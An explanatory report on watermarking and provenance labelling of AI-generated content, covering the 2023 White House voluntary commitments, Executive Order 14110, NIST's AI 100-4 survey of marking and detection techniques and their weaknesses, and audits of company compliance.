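# Watermarking in the 2023 White House AI commitments and Executive Order 14110

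## What did the companies promise, and what did the President order, in 2023?

In 2023 the United States government tried in two ways to help people recognise AI-generated pictures, video and sound. On 21 July seven AI companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. In the fifth ("the pledge"), they promised to develop watermarks or provenance records for the audio and visual material their systems produce. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the order"). One section told federal agencies to study how to authenticate and label digital content and then to write guidance on it. Neither document legally required companies to mark anything.

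A watermark is information embedded in the content itself (in pixels, sound or word choice), usually so that it is hard to remove. Provenance is the origin of a piece of content and the history of its changes. Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, with a cryptographic signature that shows who vouched for the record and whether it has changed since. Synthetic content is images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly modified.

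An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes a specification for signed metadata, and users see the resulting records as Content Credentials. A valid credential does not make a picture truthful, because the system does not assess whether the provenance data are true (C2PA, 2025).

On 22 May 2023, before the companies signed, an apparently AI-generated image of black smoke beside a building spread on Twitter with a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Stock indices dipped briefly, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023). Accounts that shared the image included one posing as Bloomberg News and the real account of the Russian broadcaster RT.

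Biden was at least as worried about fake voices. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, recalled that the president had seen fake images of himself and of his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of a voice into a whole fake conversation. Boak and O'Brien (2023) write in *Biden signing new AI order* that the prospect of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling and watermarking. He was also thinking of older Americans who might get a scam call from what sounded like a relative.

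### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI published the full July text. The fifth commitment has a heading and one paragraph, and most of its phrases set limits.

The companies commit to mechanisms that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". This wording lets each company choose its method. A developer could keep the promise by only attaching signed metadata to its pictures, or by only putting a watermark in the pixels. The text does not define "robust" or list the edits that a mark must survive.

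The phrase "audio or visual" excludes text, so the pledge doesn't cover a fake news article or a phishing email written by a chatbot, even though four of the five models that the July text names as the state of the art (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan) produce text. Some of the press got this wrong. In the Reuters story *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, Bartz and Hu reported that the companies would watermark "all forms of content", including text. DW's *AI* (2023) made the same mistake, then in the next paragraph quoted an official who said that the promise "applies to audio and visual content". The error probably began with the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which refers to "content" without the restriction.

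The companies also promised "tools or APIs" for determining whether a particular piece of content came from their system, since a mark is of little use to someone who cannot detect it. (An API lets one program query another.) Each company's tool would cover only its own output, so someone with a suspicious picture would have to try one tool after another. Even if every tool came back negative, the picture could still have come from a generator whose maker never signed. The companies did not specify who could use the tools, which could be open to the public or only to journalists or other companies. Finally, they made a looser promise to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", towards a technical framework for distinguishing users' own audio and visual content from content made by AI.

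The mark should identify the service or model, but it "need not" identify the user. An investigator who found the mark on a fake recording would therefore learn which product made it, but not necessarily who requested it.

Two kinds of material are exempt. The first is audiovisual content that people can readily tell from reality, such as an obvious cartoon. The second is content designed to be readily recognisable as the product of a company's AI system. The text's example is the default voices of AI assistants, which are exempt even if they sound perfectly human, because listeners are supposed to recognise them already.

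The watermarking commitment is weakest on timing. The duty to mark applies to publicly available systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and the text gives no date for that development. A company that released a generator in the autumn of 2023 and finished its marking system in the spring of 2024 would have had no duty to mark the older product's output. A company that never finished would have broken its promise to develop a system, but no one could have said when. The lack of a date is hard to reconcile with Biden's statement, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that the companies would implement the commitments "immediately".

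The companies "intend" the promise to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The promise has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, and the duration clause doesn't specify whether federal, state or foreign regulations would count.

### Who signed, and for which models

Seven companies made commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

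The wording of the fifth commitment did not change between July and September, but the commitment covers only systems "within scope", and the scope clause at the head of the document did change. In July, the clause said that where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier were the four text models above and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) interpreted this to mean that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

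The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself has produced. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of compliance, describes this as a change to the original scope. Neither the September text nor its fact sheet makes clear whether the first seven companies switched to the new wording.

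The change matters most for companies behind the leaders. Such a company could release one image generator after another without the July clause covering any of them, because each fell short of the best product on the market. The September clause covers each new generator that is more powerful than the company's previous best. It still leaves out a smaller, cheaper generator that a company sells beside its flagship, because that generator is not more powerful than the flagship, though its pictures may deceive people just as well.

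Four cases show how the wording works in practice.

| Case | July 2023 text | September 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A photorealistic image from a new and stronger generator | Inside, if the generator beats the industry frontier and came out after the company had developed its marking system | Inside, if the generator beats the company's own best model and came out after the company had developed its marking system |
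| An image from DALL-E 2 itself | Outside: DALL-E 2 is part of the frontier that a model has to exceed | Outside: DALL-E 2 was already on the market and cannot exceed its maker's own best |
| A chatbot's essay | Outside: text | Outside: text |
| An assistant's default voice | Outside: exempt as readily recognisable | Outside: exempt as readily recognisable |

The pledge covers only the first case, and only conditionally. The second means that the image tools people were using in July 2023 could keep producing unmarked pictures indefinitely.

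In a slightly different version of the fourth case, the one Biden feared, the same company sells software that imitates a particular person's voice. The exemption for default voices no longer applies, and the output is plainly audio, but it is harder to decide whether the system is within scope. The July clause includes a benchmark for images but none for voices. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments would probably not cover narrow systems without the breadth of GPT-4. The mention of DALL-E 2, which only makes images, counts against that reading for image systems. The July text doesn't settle the question for voice cloning, and the September text helps only if a company has an earlier voice model to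 compare.

### Reactions in the summer of 2023

Most critics focused on enforcement. James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. O'Brien and Miller (2023), who quote him in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, add that the commitments lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

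The CNAS researchers were friendlier and more specific. Fist applauded the commitments but wanted a way for companies to prove that they had kept them, since a company could do something on paper without doing it well enough to reduce a risk. Caleb Withers called the omission of text a missed opportunity, and warned that people who want to avoid detection can generally defeat a watermark by altering the content, for instance by paraphrasing a passage or editing an image. Paul Scharre, the centre's director of studies, considered the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

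Others objected to which companies took part. The public radio network NPR quoted Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, as saying that established firms can "game" such arrangements while newcomers have no say. Michigan Public also ran the report, as *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023).

*Bravo to AI companies that agreed to voluntary commitments* welcomed the pledge because a company that marks its output may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a joint promise eases that pressure. It still allowed that some companies might build a robust system, some a weak one and some none at all. It also expected enforcement to be very difficult for open-source systems, because their users can switch the marking off.

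The pledge contains no penalty, no auditor and no reporting duty specific to watermarks. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed to an indirect way to enforce it, through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of its founding statute, and it has treated broken public promises as deceptive. But it would first have to show a breach, which is hard because the pledge sets no deadline and doesn't define "robust".

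The administration answered that the commitments were only a beginning. In the NPR report that Michigan Public carried, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce them, but also that "we do need legislation". Biden called them a promising step and said that managing the risk would take new laws, regulations and oversight. By September the White House was describing them as "an important bridge to government action" and was already preparing an executive order.

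### The order

On paper, the order went further than the pledge in one respect, because it covered text. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines watermarking as embedding information, "typically difficult to remove", into AI outputs, including photos, videos, audio clips and text, to check whether the output is authentic or to learn about its origin, later changes and transmission. Under this definition, only AI output can carry a watermark, so a genuine photograph from a government camera would need some other means of authentication, such as signed metadata. The order also dealt with authenticating such genuine content.

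The main provisions are in Section 4.5, headed "Reducing the Risks Posed by Synthetic Content". It set out four steps to build the capacity to identify and label synthetic content, and to establish the authenticity and provenance of digital content, synthetic or not, produced by or for the federal government.

- **(a) A report.** Within 240 days the Secretary of Commerce had to report to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues instructions to federal agencies, and to the president's national security adviser. The report had to identify existing standards, tools, methods and practices, and possible new ones, on six subjects: authenticating content and tracking its provenance; labelling synthetic content, for example with watermarks; detecting synthetic content; preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate imagery of real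 people without their consent; testing the software used for all of these; and auditing and maintaining synthetic content.
- **(b) Guidance on tools.** Within 180 days of submitting that report, Commerce had to develop guidance, in coordination with OMB, on the existing tools and practices for authenticating content and detecting synthetic content.
- **(c) Instructions to agencies.** Within 180 days of that guidance, OMB had to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the digital content that they themselves produce or publish.
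- **(d) Purchasing rules.** The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's procurement rules, had to consider amending them to take account of the guidance. This step had no deadline.

The first step led to AI 100-4, the NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the standards agency within the Commerce Department.

The deadline for each of the two sets of guidance was counted from the completion of the previous step, so a late report would delay everything after it. If every office used all its time, OMB's instructions would come 600 days after the signing. The order required the Council only to "consider" changing the procurement rules. Still, that was the only step in Section 4.5 that might have reached private companies, since a firm that wanted to sell to the government would have had to meet any new contract terms.

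Section 10.1(b), on the government's own use of AI, gave OMB 150 days to issue general guidance to agencies. Item (viii)(C) called for that guidance to include recommendations on "reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label output from generative AI". These recommendations were due about three months before Commerce's survey of labelling methods. Item (viii)(C) concerns what agencies make with generative AI, while Section 4.5(c) covers all official content, including ordinary photographs and recorded speeches.

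At a conference covered by Fortune (2023), Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House's science and technology office, explained why official content should be labelled. She said every citizen should be able to know that an image or video from the government is authentic. Agencies can sign their own content even though they cannot make forgers mark fakes, and people can then treat an unsigned "official" video with suspicion.

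Section 4.5 imposed duties only on federal bodies. It did not require companies to watermark images, attach metadata or publish a detector (software that tests for a watermark). Under Section 4.2(a), however, Commerce had to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training plans, security and safety test results. That section relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order included no comparable requirement for synthetic content. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Digiday that an executive order is "somewhat limited" by definition and that Congress needed to be able to act.

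Biden's speech at the signing made the order's provisions on AI-generated content sound more far-reaching than they were. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023), he said that Commerce would help develop standards to watermark and clearly label AI-generated content, and that when people's loved ones heard their voice on the phone, "they'll know it's really you". Section 4.5 of the order provided for a report, two sets of guidance and a possible change to purchasing rules, none of which would have put a mark on a fraudster's phone call.

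Two days after the signing, Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory and Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, published *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues* (DiResta and Willner, 2023). They support watermarking but argue that much of the harm, especially sexual imagery of children and of people who have not consented, comes from open-source models, and that bad actors who use those models will not mark what they make. This objection also applies to the companies' pledge. Section 4.6 of the order required a public consultation on models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, including the risk that users remove the models' safeguards, but it did not link the consultation to watermarking.

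DiResta and Willner's second point is that once some AI content carries a watermark, a fake without one may look more genuine to people and platforms than before. Cameras and publishers will meanwhile certify some real pictures and not others, so viewers will face AI content with and without watermarks, and real content with and without certificates. DiResta and Willner already saw this kind of confusion in the war between Israel and Hamas, where people had dismissed authentic images of atrocities as fakes because an AI image detector had wrongly flagged them. They wanted the order to include public education in judging what is authentic, but it did not.

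## What does NIST's report say about how marks on AI content work and fail?

NIST did the technical groundwork for the report that Section 4.5(a) of the order required from the Secretary of Commerce by 26 June 2024. It issued a request for information in December 2023, according to the law firm Covington & Burling. On 29 April 2024 it published a draft of AI 100-4, with comments due by 2 June. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* describes the document as an input to the Secretary's report. NIST's editorial board approved the final version on 18 November, nearly five months after the Secretary's deadline. The US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, announced it two days later, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*.

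Several organisations with a stake in marking technology commented on the draft, including Adobe, Digimarc, Truepic and C2PA. NIST's published list of commenters also includes the child-protection group Thorn, the record companies' trade association and the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

AI 100-4 surveys research and existing tools. It sets no standard and is not binding, and its disclaimer says that naming a product is not an endorsement. A speaker quoted in Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) said that the April drafts were "laying more bricks in the wall" and giving people a shared vocabulary, rather than trying to solve problems.

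NIST is noticeably more sceptical in the final version than in the draft. In the April draft, it wrote that watermarking could "frequently" identify text from language models, and that attacks on cryptographically applied watermarks were comparatively difficult. In the November final version, it added figures on rewritten text and forgery, which the draft's watermarking section had lacked, and wrote that researchers had "consistently found" most current schemes vulnerable to removal. It also added a section on how people read labels. It dropped a review of each type of content and a table on adoption, which had described provenance tracking as done mainly by well-resourced software and media organisations.

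### Two families of technique

NIST divides the field into provenance tracking and detection. When someone makes or edits content, provenance tracking records where it came from in a watermark or metadata. Detection is the attempt to establish afterwards whether content is synthetic, either by finding such a record or by finding traces that the generating software left. NIST defines a watermark more broadly than the order does, so under NIST's definition a camera could watermark a genuine photograph.

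A watermark can be overt, such as a logo across a picture that everyone can see, or covert, so that only software can read it. The developer can make the detector public or keep it private. The mark can signal only that it is present, or it can carry data such as the name of a model or a link to a fuller record. The pledge left these choices to the companies. Even a presence-only mark could meet its requirement to identify the service or model, if only one service used that mark.

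NIST describes a trade-off between a watermark's robustness, its capacity and the distortion it causes. Suppose that an image can absorb 1,000 tiny alterations before anyone notices. A presence-only mark can use all 1,000 to repeat one signal, so it survives the loss of many of them. A mark that carries a 100-bit serial number has only ten alterations for each bit, and moderate damage may make it unreadable. The designer can alter the image further to make more room for the mark, but eventually people will notice. Some designs ease the trade-off by using features of the image that survive a particular edit, such as rotation.

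Private detectors, like the separate company tools in the pledge, scale badly, and users have to trust their answers. A public detector lets anyone build a checking service, and one service can cover many generators. But publishing everything needed for detection may help people forge the mark, and someone trying to evade detection can check whether they have succeeded. NIST's list of unsolved problems includes designing a watermark that combines the reach of a public detector with the security of a private one.

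### How a watermark gets into a picture

The simplest covert method changes the least significant bits of pixels. A computer typically stores the brightness of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, written in eight binary digits. Changing the last digit turns 200 (11001000) into 201 (11001001), a change too small to see. Software can write a message into the last digits of chosen pixels, and a detector that knows which pixels to read can recover it. The method takes little computation, but ordinary compression, cropping or scaling can destroy the message.

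Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into an image that fits the user's prompt. The "tree ring" watermark, a sturdier approach, hides a pattern in that initial noise, which influences the whole image. Someone who has the model can later estimate the initial noise from the image and check it for the pattern. Because detection requires the model, the method is suitable mainly for private detectors. NIST adds that the watermark can carry only a limited amount of information and that researchers had demonstrated it only for images.

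### How a watermark gets into text

In text, the mark has to go into the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and usually draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) changed these odds to embed a mark.

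Before each new token, the watermarking software runs the previous token through a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled number. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model then samples the next token as usual. The resulting text reads normally but contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without the model or the prompt.

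The count then goes into a standard statistical test. Let T be the number of tokens, γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list and G the number of green tokens in the text. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will use about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector calculates how many standard deviations the real count lies above that expectation:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

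If half the vocabulary is on the green list, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would be expected to contain 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A count of 140 is 40 above that, or about 5.7 standard deviations (z = 5.7). Kirchenbauer and colleagues count any z above 4 as a detection, which unmarked text reaches about three times in 100,000. At 5.7, the chance of a false alarm is below one in 100 million. They tested the method on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small open model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

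The same share of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a short text than in a long one, because z grows with the square root of the length, T. The table holds the share at 70% and varies only T.

| Tokens (T) | Green tokens (G) | z | Above 4? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14 | 1.8 | No |
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 | No |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | No, exactly on the line |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | Yes |
| 400 | 280 | 8.0 | Yes |

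A strong mark can still be detected in a short text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of 36 tokens in which 28 were green, where chance predicted nine. A mark that strong requires many plausible choices of wording, and often there are few. With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives a red word a probability of 99.9%, as it might for "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus raises the combined probability of the green alternatives only from 0.1% to 0.7%, and the model will almost certainly still write "Obama".

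A larger bonus would mark such text more strongly but would also produce wrong words. NIST's extreme example is the answer to "1 + 1 =", which looks the same whether a person or a machine wrote it. Much computer code is similarly predictable. In the test on 500 passages, the misses were typically ones in which the model had reproduced human writing from its training data. The limit applies to recent systems too. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a language model in commercial use, notes that a watermark cannot shift a word choice that is nearly certain.

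Repetition can cause the opposite error, making human writing look watermarked. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", every use of the full name in a human-written article counts as a hit. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this.

### Signed metadata and C2PA

C2PA's specification for signed metadata covers images, audio and video. For an AI-generated picture, the process runs roughly as follows.

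1. The generator writes a record that states, for example, which tool made the picture and when.
2. Software runs the picture and the record through a hash function to get a short fingerprint. Any later change to either one gives a different fingerprint.
3. The signer, here the company behind the generator, uses a secret private key to produce a signature for that fingerprint.
4. The company attaches a certificate, in which an outside certificate authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to the company.
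5. The recipient's software recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signature with the public key and looks up whether the authority is on a list of trusted ones. C2PA was still compiling its default list when NIST finished its report.

If every check succeeds, the recipient has good reason to believe that the named company signed this record for this picture and that nobody has altered either since. NIST compares the signature to a notary's. It shows that someone vouched for the contents, but recipients can trust those contents only as far as they trust the signer. A camera may sign a photograph that its own built-in AI has modified. Someone may steal a key, or break into a certificate authority and issue certificates in false names. Anyone can also write their own certificate, which will pass the mathematical check but fail the check against the trusted list, so the software has to make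 that difference clear to users.

More often, the record disappears. Many platforms strip metadata from uploaded files, often to protect privacy, since metadata may reveal where and when someone took a photograph. Text usually loses its metadata when a user copies it from one document to another. One remedy is to keep the record in an outside database and watermark the picture with an identifier that software can use to find the record. NIST noted that such databases did not yet exist on a wide scale. It also suggested using a robust watermark and signed metadata together, because the watermark is more likely to survive when content is shared and the metadata can hold more detail.

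The evidence on C2PA was limited. NIST found that evaluation of the system had come mainly from C2PA's own harms modelling, in which the group considered who might suffer from its misuse, for instance through loss of privacy or overreliance on it. Harms modelling doesn't measure whether the system delivers its benefits. Outside experts had raised concerns about security and complexity, and NIST suggested further analysis, including adversarial testing.

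### Removal and forgery

NIST separates two qualities that the pledge's word "robust" could cover. It calls a mark robust if it survives innocent changes such as compression, cropping or light rewording, and secure if it also withstands people trying to remove or forge it. A company could therefore keep a promise of robustness, in NIST's sense, with a mark that fails against a determined opponent, as most marks did on the evidence available in 2024.

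Researchers had proved that a capable attacker can reliably remove any image watermark that leaves the pixels close to those of the unmarked original. The proof doesn't cover watermarks added through the starting noise, but experimenters also removed tree-ring marks, which are added this way, under favourable conditions. Audio watermarks withstood the kinds of distortion used in their training but did much worse against others. NIST had little research to report on video.

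A text watermark is easier to detect and harder to remove in longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had calculated that in their strictest version, where the model uses no red tokens, an opponent who changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves z at about 6.3. Thorough rewriting changes far more than a fifth of a text, and NIST cites work in which detection fell to 20% for heavily rewritten texts of about 225 words. In practical settings, however, rewriting only slightly reduced the detection of texts longer than about 400 words. The watermark was therefore weakest on short material such as social media posts and product reviews.

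Several proofs show that an opponent can in principle defeat any text watermark, but they depend on assumptions about the opponent's resources and how much quality the text may lose. Another result, however, shows that detection improves exponentially with the number of independent samples from the same source. An account that posts hundreds of machine-written messages should therefore be easier to identify than the author of one essay. NIST left open how much the effort of removing a watermark would hinder malicious users.

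Forgery can do a different kind of harm by putting one company's mark on someone else's content. In tests on images, forged marks reduced detectors' performance by around 5 to 20%, depending on the method. In one text experiment, detectors attributed 80% of the forged passages to a model that had not written them. NIST observed that this may matter little to someone who only wants to know whether any AI wrote a text, but it matters a great deal to a company whose mark appears on illegal images. If forgeries become common, people may start ignoring watermarks altogether.

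### Detection without marks, and what people make of labels

When content carries no mark, a detector has to look for other traces, such as shadows that don't match the light or unusually predictable wording. The results NIST collected vary widely. Image detectors tested on generators they hadn't been trained on were 61 to 70% accurate in one 2023 paper and 50 to 62% accurate in a 2022 paper. Guessing gives 50% on an even mix of real and fake. Accuracy ranged from 62 to 99% for video and from 50% to well above 90% for audio. Text detectors did little better than chance on short samples, and they flagged non-native speakers' English as machine-written more often than native speakers' English. Human judgement of sound, pictures and video was close to chance in a 2024 study.

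A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate false alarms from missed synthetic content. Some researchers prefer to fix the false alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.01%, and then report how much synthetic content the detector still catches. A school would need this measure, because a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 100 students wrongly accused for every 10,000 honest essays. NIST also recommended testing detectors on content from generators they had not seen before, and warned that some defences had withstood one set of attacks but failed against another.

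Even a correct result is useful only if people understand it. In one study that NIST cites, provenance information lowered trust in manipulated media. But when a label marked the information as incomplete or invalid, people trusted even media that wasn't deceptive less than when they saw no label. If that reaction is widespread, showing flawed records could be worse than showing none. Viewers also tend to confuse the label "AI-generated", which describes how a picture was made, with "manipulated", which warns that it may deceive.

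Section 4.5(a) also covered sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. NIST reviewed filters on training data, prompts and outputs, shared databases of fingerprints for known images, and adversarial testing before release, all of which have gaps. The developers of LAION-5B, a widely used set of training images, tried to filter out explicit material, but investigators still found real child abuse images in it. Testing carries a legal risk because companies have no immunity if a test produces an illegal image. NIST found a lack of evidence that provenance labels reduce the harm. A label doesn't prevent harm to the person depicted, and a false AI mark on a real photograph could make investigators less likely to look for a real child.

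NIST concluded that none of these techniques is a comprehensive solution, that the value of each depends on its use, and that they will succeed only alongside social measures such as public education. Its summary also warns, as the April draft did not, that researchers had not yet fully examined how well many of the techniques work and that most "may be years away from widespread deployment on mobile devices". NIST did not specify which techniques or how many years.

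## Have the companies kept the promise?

Eight of the 16 signatories made AI systems for pictures or sound. By the end of 2024, all of these but Apple had published some evidence of marking what those systems produced. There is much less evidence on whether the marks are still readable when the content reaches people.

The counts come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published in August 2025. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every signatory on each. They used only what the companies had made public by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. A "no" means they found too little public evidence. The company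 may still have kept its word in private, since only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged it to publish anything.

Four indicators cover the pledge: robust marking for audio, robust marking for visual content, tools for checking whether the company's own system made a piece of content, and joint work on a technical framework.

The companies averaged 92.2% on these four, the highest score for any of the eight commitments. Public reporting came next, at 64%. Fourteen companies got full marks on the pledge, but eight of them (Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI) got all four points by default because their main models made no audio or images. Of the eight that did, Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 100%. Stability AI scored 75% because the team found no evidence that it marked audio. Apple, which had signed only five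 months before the cut-off, scored 0%. It had announced that it would label AI images in their metadata but had not shown that it was doing so. Wang and colleagues give the average for these eight as 83.9%, though the scores in their table average 84.4%.

The default points arose because the White House asked every company for the same eight promises, even though it acknowledged in its September 2023 text that companies have different responsibilities depending on their part in developing AI. The scorers also applied the default unevenly. They assigned each company a flagship model and gave IBM and Nvidia full marks because their flagships produced text. The flagships they chose for Meta and Microsoft also produced text, but they judged those two companies on their other products. They would not have examined an image generator that IBM or Nvidia offered alongside its flagship.

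### What the seven original signatories did

The study's appendix gives a reason for every score. The reasons for the seven companies that signed in July 2023 are below.

| Company | Images and video | Audio | Way to check content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Watermark on every image and video from its Nova models | Point by default: Nova made no audio | API for the watermark of its older Titan image generator, with an update for Nova on the way |
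| Anthropic | Point by default | Point by default | Point by default |
| Google | SynthID, its own watermark | SynthID | SynthID's detector |
| Inflection | Point by default | Point by default | Point by default |
| Meta | Visible indicators on photorealistic images | AudioSeal, a watermark for AI-generated speech | Tools it described itself as building |
| Microsoft | Signed metadata | Watermark on speech from its "personal voice" feature | Content Credentials Verify, a website that reads signed metadata |
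| OpenAI | Watermarking that it calls tamper-resistant | The same | Tool that estimates how likely it is that DALL-E 3 made an image |

All five companies that earned their points also took part in joint work on standards. They sat on C2PA's steering committee, along with Adobe.

Some of these points are generous. To earn the audio point, a company had to have developed a marking system and used it in a public model. The scorers gave Meta the point for introducing AudioSeal, without mentioning a product that used it. Meta also got the point for detection tools because it "mentions building" them, although Apple got nothing for its announced plan to label images. The scorers say they credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps.

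By March 2025, these companies still differed in how much the public could check. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that Meta described using an invisible watermark, visible marks and metadata on its images, but did not share the model that detects the invisible watermark. Google watermarked images from its Imagen models and offered a related open-source detection tool. Stability AI, from the second group of signatories, used an open-source watermarking library for some of its models, so anyone could run the decoder.

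Signed metadata is easier for outsiders to check, because one public website can read the records of every company that follows the C2PA specification. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft staff, shows that pictures from Microsoft's Designer app still carried these records, called Content Credentials, in early 2026. The website can't check a file that has lost its record.

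### What a full score leaves open

The word "robust" appears in the names of two indicators but not in their scoring criteria. A company passed if it had a marking system for "any of" its public models, even just one, and nobody tested whether the mark lasted. Wang and colleagues also didn't examine whether platforms keep the mark after a user posts a picture, whether they show a label, or whether viewers notice the label.

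The scores also can't show that the pledge caused the companies' actions. The team's automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, and Microsoft had helped to found C2PA in 2021. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that large AI companies have their own reasons to mark content. Models get worse when they train on AI-generated material, so developers benefit from being able to recognise it, and a company that also runs a social network may be liable for harmful content there. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of any future commitments publish a report after six months, partly to show which actions they would not have taken otherwise.

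An earlier review reached similar conclusions by a different method. In July 2024, a year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented on the answers. She found more progress on watermarking and red-teaming (testers trying to make a system misbehave) than on information sharing and public reporting. The agreement between the two reviews is only somewhat reassuring, because both relied on the companies' accounts of themselves.

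Watermarking was one of the better-kept promises, but outside critics thought companies were keeping the commitments as a whole badly. According to Hindi (2024), in *Hickok*, Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan who commented for Heikkilä's article, thought that technology companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI and that the United States needed regulation. Another one-year review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, called adherence "patchy".

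### Text, which the pledge left out

Companies have done less about text, and what they have done is harder for outsiders to use. OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text, then withdrew it as unreliable. In 2024 it reportedly decided against watermarking ChatGPT's answers, partly because people might use the product less (Fábrega, Bhattacharya et al., *AI Watermarking*, 2026). That decision did not violate the pledge, which left text out.

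Google went further and published a version of SynthID for text. However, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) report in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that a detector needs the generator's settings, and that outsiders have to apply for access to the main settings used in Google's own deployment. They tested the public version with only five prompts and detected the watermark in four of the original answers but in none of the reworded or summarised versions.

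Microsoft's report leaves out text for related reasons. C2PA's signed metadata works for text only in formats that can hold it, such as PDF and Office files, and Young and colleagues consider text watermarks too error-prone for many uses.

### What audits of generators and platforms found

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators rather than relying on the companies' own accounts, and published the software they used to look for marks. Only 38% of the generators had adequate machine-readable marking, and 8% had adequate visible labelling of deepfakes (AI images that could pass for genuine pictures of real people, places or events).

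The low figure for visible labels partly reflects a strict definition. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a label only if it was part of the picture. They excluded notices beside the picture on the generator's website because these would disappear when someone shared the image. They were also measuring readiness for new European rules that did not yet apply, so an unmarked picture broke no law at the time.

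A generator without adequate marks didn't necessarily break the pledge, because the sample covered the market at large, including companies that had never signed. Many image apps also run on a model that another company developed, and the developer's promise doesn't by itself put a mark on the app's pictures. This helps to explain how 92.2% and 38% can both be right. The 92.2% measures whether signatories had published evidence of some marking, with full credit for those that had nothing to mark, while the 38% is the share of generators people actually use that had adequate marks.

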